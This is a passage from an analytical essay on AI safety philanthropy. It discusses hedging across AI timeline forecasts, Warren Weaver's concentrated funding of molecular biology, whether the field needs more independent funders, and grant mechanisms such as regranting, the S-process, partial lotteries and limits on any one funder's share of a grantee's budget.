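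Ord and Dickens are partly counting different things. Ord notices how many people call for work on early AI, while Dickens asks whether the current work would succeed if AI came early, and even work on a two-year grant can fail to. Under the model, the dominant funder should put more than 64% on early AI if the rest of the field leans towards late AI, as it does by Dickens's count, and less if the field leans towards early AI, as Ord suspects. A list of grants can't settle this without a judgement about when each one would produce results.

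### Paying for forecasts the funder doubts

Spreading bets could create false balance if outsiders mistake a funder's deliberate variety for a real division in the evidence. A well-meaning funder could accidentally create the kind of doubt that tobacco companies paid for. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2035, and a funder pays five groups that expect it before then and five that expect it later. An adviser who counts the groups will put the chance at 50%.

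The danger is smaller if the funder pays for work instead of opinions. Someone with Kokotajlo's timeline could sincerely run a doctoral programme because of the 24% chance he gave to dates after January 2037, and no one would need to argue that AI is far away. The funder could also publish its own probabilities alongside such grants so that nobody mistakes the grants for its forecast.

But such a programme would only prepare the field for late AI. To also reduce shared errors in the field's forecasts, the funder would have to support people who really expect AI later, and let them say so.

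That gives applicants a reason to pretend. Suppose a fund is reserved for people who expect AI after 2040. Of 100 possible applicants, ten really do, and a tenth of the other 90 are willing to say so for the money. The fund would then draw 19 applicants, nine of whom don't believe the forecast they would be paid to defend. They would be complying for the same reason as in premise 2, but their compliance would push stated forecasts towards late dates.

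Grantmakers could guard against insincerity by looking for people who published their timelines before the fund existed, or who have had some success forecasting AI systems a year ahead. The problem is probably not new. One EA Forum user suggested that doubting that advanced AI will arrive soon may have become low-status among effective altruists and risky for their funding. If so, some researchers already hide their belief in later timelines, and a fund that welcomed this view would let them say what they think.

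A harder problem is that grantmakers may choose badly among projects whose premise they doubt. Grantmakers who expect advanced AI soon, for example, might pick the proposal assuming a later arrival that seems most reasonable to them, which is probably the one closest to their own view.

### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

Scientific philanthropy's best-known success came from concentrating money on one field. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932 and decided to fund work that applied the tools of physics and chemistry to biology. The division spent about 80% of its budget on this work for some two decades before the discovery of DNA's structure, according to FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research. Weaver spent the rest looking for the next field to build.

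Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation thought that if he spread his funds too widely, they would "lose significance through scattering". In the field he backed, many key experiments barely worked for the first five years, and the field had no name until he called it molecular biology in 1938. By 1965, it had produced 18 Nobel Prizes, and 15 of the winners had received Rockefeller money, on average about 20 years earlier. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly".

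Weaver clearly influenced what scientists worked on. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he and his staff looked for researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological questions. So a funder can redirect a field and do a great deal of good. But people remember Weaver because he succeeded, and the prizes are weaker evidence than they look. If Rockefeller money reached four-fifths of the field, its recipients would have won about 14 of the 18 prizes even if Weaver had picked them at random.

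Weaver also concentrated on a field rather than on a date or a single theory. His grants covered chemical bonds, the way genes govern metabolism, photosynthesis, vitamins and radiation therapy for cancer. The rest of biology continued without his grants, and the foundation's medical division had its own programme. In the share model, a funder with a small share of biology funding should concentrate its grants, even if it supplies nearly all the money for one new branch.

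Weaver's bet also took two decades to mature, which is too long for a funder who relies on a single forecast of early AI. Such a funder would reject the closest equivalent in AI safety, a new research field intended for the 2040s. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, Weaver urged it to wind down its support once government and industry had begun to pay for the research, and the programme closed in 1951 after 18 years.

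Weaver's warning about scattering exposes a weakness in the model, which assumes that a bet's value is proportional to its size. A new field may need a minimum number of laboratories, teachers and students before it achieves anything. If so, token grants for late AI would be a waste, and a funder should either give the second forecast enough to reach that minimum or not fund it at all. A dominant funder can usually afford to give enough. Even a tenth of a billion-dollar annual budget is $100 million. FreakTakes makes a similar suggestion to the new AI philanthropists, who in its view have enough money to support several Weavers at once.

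Grantmakers' time may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more in AI and biosecurity, and a serious programme for late AI would use some of that time. In 2016, though, Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with part-time help from one to three colleagues, and much less benefit from each additional person. If that still holds, Coefficient Giving would probably gain more from one specialist in slow projects than from one more person working on early AI.

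## Whether more funders would work better

A dominant funder wouldn't need to back forecasts it doubts if other funders backed them instead. Coefficient Giving could then put all its AI money on its best guess without losing any direct value. People who expect AI to arrive late would pay for the slow projects, and would probably choose them better than grantmakers who doubt that timeline.

Having more funders helps only if they disagree. Suppose Coefficient Giving split into two equal organisations that both kept its forecast and its grantmaking policy. In the share model, the field's funding would be just as weighted towards early AI as before, because the result depends on what funders back and not on how many funders there are.

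If funders form their forecasts independently, some spread arises by chance. Suppose each funder has a 70% chance of favouring early AI and a 30% chance of favouring late AI, and puts all its money on the forecast it favours. A single funder then funds only one forecast. Two funders cover both forecasts 42% of the time, and five do so 83% of the time.

### Two funders or one twice as large

In July 2026 Jack Lewars asked readers to choose between a Coefficient Giving twice as big and two Coefficient Givings of the present size. He preferred the two. He doesn't want the existing one to shrink, but he wants much of the new wealth from AI companies to go to other grantmakers. He sees five problems with the present concentration:

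1. Many grantees depend on one funder, so a single programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether they survive.
2. The blind spots of that funder and its staff can leave good work without money.
3. A scandal or financial loss at one organisation would hurt everyone it supports.
4. The same team can't easily assess both $100,000 grants to new groups and $100 million grants to established ones.
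5. The dominant funder shapes which causes and organisations anyone evaluates at all, and smaller funders usually follow its assessments.

Lewars was writing about GiveWell and all of Coefficient Giving's causes, so he doesn't discuss diversifying across AI timelines. But his list covers both survival and beliefs. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan, which is how compliance would start.

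He accepts that a dominant organisation can try to hedge internally, but argues that smart people thinking independently in separate organisations will hedge better than the same people in one office. He offers no data for this, but it is plausible because colleagues share a boss and a main donor, and talk to each other a lot. A single organisation also has an advantage, which is that it can see its whole portfolio and deliberately fill gaps. In the 70% example, two independent funders still back the same forecast 58% of the time, while one funder that chose to split its budget would always cover both. Separate funders are therefore most useful when the dominant one won't hedge.

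Lewars also doubts that the two largest organisations, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, could spend the coming money. Together they granted about $1.4 billion last year, and he is sceptical of any large organisation that says it can more than double its grants in a year. But Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments were on track to almost triple in 2026, so his rule already looks too strict for that programme.

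His historical example is Warren Buffett, who in 2006 pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting a foundation of similar size. Buffett has since excluded the Gates Foundation from his estate plans and, in 2026, from his mid-year giving. This shows that a large funder can lose a major donor, but not whether a separate Buffett foundation would have done more good.

Lewars declares a conflict of interest. He runs Ultra Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and manages its global health fund, so he could benefit if donors took his advice. He tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

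### What extra funders would cost

More organisations mean more duplicated work. Two funders may each make a large grant to the same group, and avoiding this takes time. Experienced grantmakers are also scarce. One estimate from early 2026 was that 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious AI safety grant evaluation, so a new foundation might hire its staff away from an existing one. Lewars accepts that newer grantmakers would probably make worse grants at first, but thinks a healthier field would be worth it. He also notes that donors can expand existing mid-sized funds instead of starting new ones.

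New foundations would add little variety if they hired people with the same views. Lewars replies that plenty of capable people work outside effective altruism, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. That is a good answer for global health, but few aid workers could judge a proposal to test AI models for deception. Some could probably run an AI safety training programme or manage a portfolio of small grants.

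Lewars treats the unilateralist's curse as perhaps the most worrying objection. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs only one of them to misjudge it. If $n$ funders judge independently and each has a probability $p$ of wrongly backing the project, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Independent funders also support good projects that others overlook. In the table, each funder is assumed to have a 5% chance of backing a given harmful project and a 60% chance of backing a given good one.

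| Independent funders | Chance a harmful project gets money | Chance a good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 84% |
| 5 | 23% | 99% |
| 15 | 54% | Almost 100% |

Suppose that 90 of every 100 proposals are good and ten are harmful. Adding a second funder gets about 22 more good projects started on average, and about half a harmful one. That is worthwhile unless a harmful project does at least 45 times as much damage as a good project does good. The case for adding a fifth funder to four is much weaker, because it brings only 1.4 more good projects and 0.4 more harmful ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful project does less than about 3.4 times as much damage as a good one does good.

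This fits Lewars's reply that the curse counts against having a hundred funders but not against having a handful. He expects Coefficient Giving to have fewer than 15 peers of its size. He adds that the paper that described the curse recommends sharing information and deferring to the group, but doesn't recommend having a single decision-maker. A lone funder has no peers who could talk it out of a mistake.

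Deferring to the group can work very well in theory. If a project needs approval from two of five funders, a harmful one has a 2.3% chance of getting money and a good one still has a 91% chance. Under this rule, the five funders do better than a single funder on both counts. However, unfashionable work is much less likely to be funded. A good project that each funder has only a 20% chance of approving would get money 67% of the time if it needed one backer, but only 26% of the time if it needed two. Funders could sensibly require a second approval for riskier projects and let any one of them fund slow, safe ones, such as a doctoral programme for the 2040s, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

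The curse is also worst when funders judge independently. If 15 funders all hired from the same small community and reached the same verdicts, they would be no more likely than one funder to back a harmful project, but they also wouldn't fund any good projects that one funder would have rejected. So critics can't fully maintain both that more funders would back more harmful projects and that they would all think alike.

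### Open Philanthropy asks for company

Coefficient Giving itself asked for more AI safety funders in October 2025, a few weeks before it dropped the name Open Philanthropy. It said other donors could correct its blind spots. It had been slow to act on its view that AI advances were making technical safety work more valuable, and was "now playing catch-up". It said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a much smaller fund that a former BlackRock portfolio manager started in 2023, had already been funding some of that work.

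The admission is good evidence for Lewars's point about blind spots, since it comes from the organisation that had one. The episode is also the clearest case in AI safety of an independent funder acting before the dominant one. But AISTOF was too small to make up for the delay, and technical grants grew sharply only when Open Philanthropy changed course. A second funder has to be fairly large for its better judgement to help the field much.

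Coefficient Giving gave other reasons for wanting more funders. Good Ventures declines some opportunities that its advisers consider outstanding, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. A right-of-centre group is also more persuasive when some of its donors are identifiably right-of-centre, as is a group working on European policy when it has European donors. Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

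Part of that advantage exists because grantees want to limit their reliance on a single funder, so a dollar from another donor can bring in roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. A small independent funder can therefore influence about twice as much money as it gives.

But the post also offered advice. Coefficient Giving's partnerships team was already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and it offered a custom portfolio to new donors giving at least $250,000 a year. A donor who follows that portfolio might save a group that Good Ventures won't fund. This does less to reduce shared errors, because the same organisation's staff still decide what looks promising. The post also directed donors to AISTOF and Longview, which choose grants independently.

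### Whether the new funders are independent

Funders with different donors can still rely on the same advisers, and funders can disagree about nearly everything even when they share a donor. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, is also one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons, but people outside Coefficient Giving evaluate the applications to Lightcone Commons.

In mid-2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, looked into the careers of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He found nobody who had made grants at a philanthropy outside effective altruism, though six had worked at mainstream charities in other roles. He relied on LinkedIn and official biographies. He was also not a neutral observer, since all five funders had turned his group down.

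The census shows that these grantmakers learned the job from each other, which makes shared blind spots more likely, but they may still disagree about AI timelines. Kokotajlo and Epoch AI's Ege Erdil move in the same circles, but in 2023 their median forecasts were 36 years apart.

Five funders rejected the group, which then ceased operations. Open Philanthropy doubted its record as a lobbyist, Longview said it had more promising options, and one SFF evaluator admitted to mainly deferring to people in Washington. All five could have refused without sharing one opinion. If each had independently had a 30% chance of funding the group, all five would still have refused 17% of the time. The group's closure had no known connection with anyone's AI timeline.

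Longview advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. One fund supports only projects whose benefits Longview can explain to a wide range of donors, which probably favours familiar ideas. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AIs. Good Ventures, the largest funder, declined to fund research on digital minds in 2024, so Macroscopic does add topics that Good Ventures has neglected. These funding choices don't show when staff at Longview or Macroscopic expect transformative AI.

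The OpenAI Foundation needs no money from Good Ventures, but its wealth is a stake of about a quarter of OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, and its life sciences lead came from Coefficient Giving. The foundation may be willing to fund critics of Coefficient Giving, but it seems less likely to fund work arguing that OpenAI should stop building more powerful models.

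Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. The pledges aren't legally binding, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. Many employees plan to give too. Thousands of people giving their own money could have more varied views than the staff of any foundation, and some may well fund Anthropic's critics.

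The new donors from Anthropic, though, probably differ less in their views on AI timelines than one would expect from so many people. People who expected AI to stall had little reason to join Anthropic, and those who joined grew rich because progress was fast. Busy donors may also take advice from colleagues or from the organisations that already dominate the field. If so, the new money would make grantees less dependent on Coefficient Giving but push the field further towards short AI timelines.

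Money from AI companies has a further drawback as funding for work that assumes AI will arrive late. If progress stalls, shares in Anthropic and OpenAI will probably fall, and grants that depend on them may all shrink at once. Researchers preparing for the 2040s would then lose funding in just the situation they were preparing for. Donors could avoid this by selling shares early and putting the proceeds into an endowment for slow projects.

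One critic of the expected Anthropic money has proposed a test of whether it distorts the field. The critic predicts that within five years, that wealth will supply more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than average. Other explanations for slow growth would be hard to rule out, but the prediction can at least be checked. The test could also compare groups that expect AI early with groups that expect it late.

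Government programmes bring in different decision-makers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a £27 million alignment fund, which received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and selected 60 grantees in its first round. OpenAI contributes £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft and AISTOF also contribute. Although some of its money comes from companies, the fund reaches many researchers who might never apply to a philanthropist in California.

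### Separating decisions without new fortunes

A dominant funder could also let other people decide how to spend part of its money. It could do this in four ways, though they wouldn't all address the same problem.

| Method | Effect on beliefs | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | Applicants need to convince only one of many people | Helps small or urgent projects |
| S-process | Minority views keep their own budget | Helps, but grants are hard to predict |
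| Partial lottery | Less reward for echoing the funder | Helps newcomers, but could hurt established groups |
| Limit on budget share | Little direct effect | Softens the loss of one funder |

Regranting means giving individuals budgets that they can spend without a committee's approval. Manifund, which runs such a programme, made 234 grants in 2025 for about $6 million, an average of about $26,000 each. Grants of that size can start a project or keep one going for a few months, but they can't replace a grant that pays for a team of 20.

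The Survival and Flourishing Fund's version is the speculation grant, which one person can approve before the main round. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists about $7.7 million of these grants to organisations that later received recommendations. Only $0.6 million, or 8%, exceeded what the later evaluation supported. That figure leaves out applicants who got no recommendation, so it may overstate how good the quick decisions were. The round considered about 120 proposals and the announcement lists 88, so around 30 are missing, and most of them had probably received a speculation grant.

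These individuals also control access to the main round. According to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, applicants need a speculation grant to be sure of consideration, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. If the people who award these grants share a forecast, some applicants who disagree with it will never reach the later evaluators.

#### The S-process

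The S-process lets several evaluators direct parts of one donor's fortune. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant they want to support, showing how much good another dollar would do as the grant grows. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators. Software then has the evaluators take turns, each giving the next dollar to whatever they value most. By contrast, according to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a donor who uses a foundation gives it money and a general direction and leaves the details to it.

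Under the S-process, an applicant needs one enthusiastic evaluator instead of a majority. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the six evaluators on the main track directed $46,000 to MIRI, while three on the freedom track directed $1.56 million to it. Lightcone got $1.25 million through the main track and $26,000 through the freedom track. Of the 88 listed grants, 28 included no money from the main track.

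The fund also created an artificial evaluator by averaging everyone's curves, which allocated nothing to MIRI. A committee that aimed for consensus might also have given MIRI nothing. The comparison is imperfect because another dollar for MIRI looked less valuable once the freedom track had funded it. MIRI's president was also on the main track, and evaluators may have avoided judging their own organisations.

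*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by an evaluator in that year's round, says that the process takes five months to reach decisions, that nobody follows an applicant from year to year, and that some evaluators' curves didn't represent their views. It estimates that the grants still probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and it credits the process with keeping the donor from handing over too much power. The organisation behind the SFF disputed several details and replied that speculation grants, which totalled more than $8 million in April and May 2026, exist to get money out faster.

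In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka announced a version open to many donors, with a round every three months. When two donors like the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, and neither can veto the other's grants. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, about 2% of what Coefficient Giving was on track to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated four SFF rounds, welcomes the new platform in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. He expects new donors would otherwise send much of their money to bureaucratic regranting organisations that make correlated mistakes. He also worries that controlling more money could damage his and other evaluators' judgement, though he says this hasn't happened to him at the SFF.

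The platform has a subtler incentive problem, because evaluators earn 2% of the money that follows their recommendations. Someone who directs $5 million receives $100,000, so they have a reason to hold opinions that donors like. According to *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka also chooses the evaluators personally unless a donor brings their own. The first group included MIRI's president, Epoch AI's chief strategy officer and Yudkowsky, who disagree about a lot but come from a small circle. The head of the Long-Term Future Fund was also an evaluator, and he manages another fund that contributed to the round.

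The S-process could still solve a problem with spreading bets, which is that grantmakers choose badly among projects whose premise they doubt. A donor who expects AI by 2030 could give $50 million to an evaluator who expects it in 2045 and has a good record of judging research. The donor would only need to trust the evaluator's judgement, not share the forecast. Nobody seems to have chosen evaluators for their AI timelines yet.

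#### Lotteries and limits on dependence

A partial lottery funds the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws lots among the rest. With an ordinary cut-off, a proposal just below the line can go from certain rejection to certain success by sounding slightly more like the funder. If half of the middle group win the lottery, the same change usually makes no difference. It matters only at the edges of the group, where it raises the chance of a grant by 50 percentage points instead of 100. So a lottery reduces the reward for compliance, although applicants still have to get past the people who reject the worst proposals.

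The case for lotteries in AI safety rests mainly on simulations such as Avin's and Sakamoto's. Because bad luck in a lottery could end an established researcher's career, it would be safer to use lotteries for first grants but not renewals. No major AI safety funder appears to do this.

A limit on one funder's share of a grantee's budget addresses survival more directly. If a group with a budget of $4 million gets at most half from Coefficient Giving, it would lose no more than $2 million if that funder withdrew, and would have some chance of carrying on. But a strict limit hurts groups that other donors dislike. If an organisation preparing for late AI could raise only $200,000 elsewhere, the same rule would let Coefficient Giving contribute no more than $200,000, however good the work was.

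Matching grants are a gentler way to diversify grantees' funding, and Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar for this reason. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund made $9.7 million of its $34.3 million in recommendations conditional on outside donations, including $1.39 million of the $1.61 million recommended for MIRI. The fund hasn't reported whether recipients became less dependent on their largest funder. The evaluator who criticised the 2026 round calls the matching system a mess, and Habryka plans to give matching requests no special treatment in Lightcone Commons.

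Neither a limit nor a match changes who judges the work, so either would affect beliefs only indirectly. A researcher whose second donor would keep paying her can tell the first that its forecast is wrong without losing all her funding. The second donor gives her much less freedom if both expect AI by 2030 and take advice from the same people.
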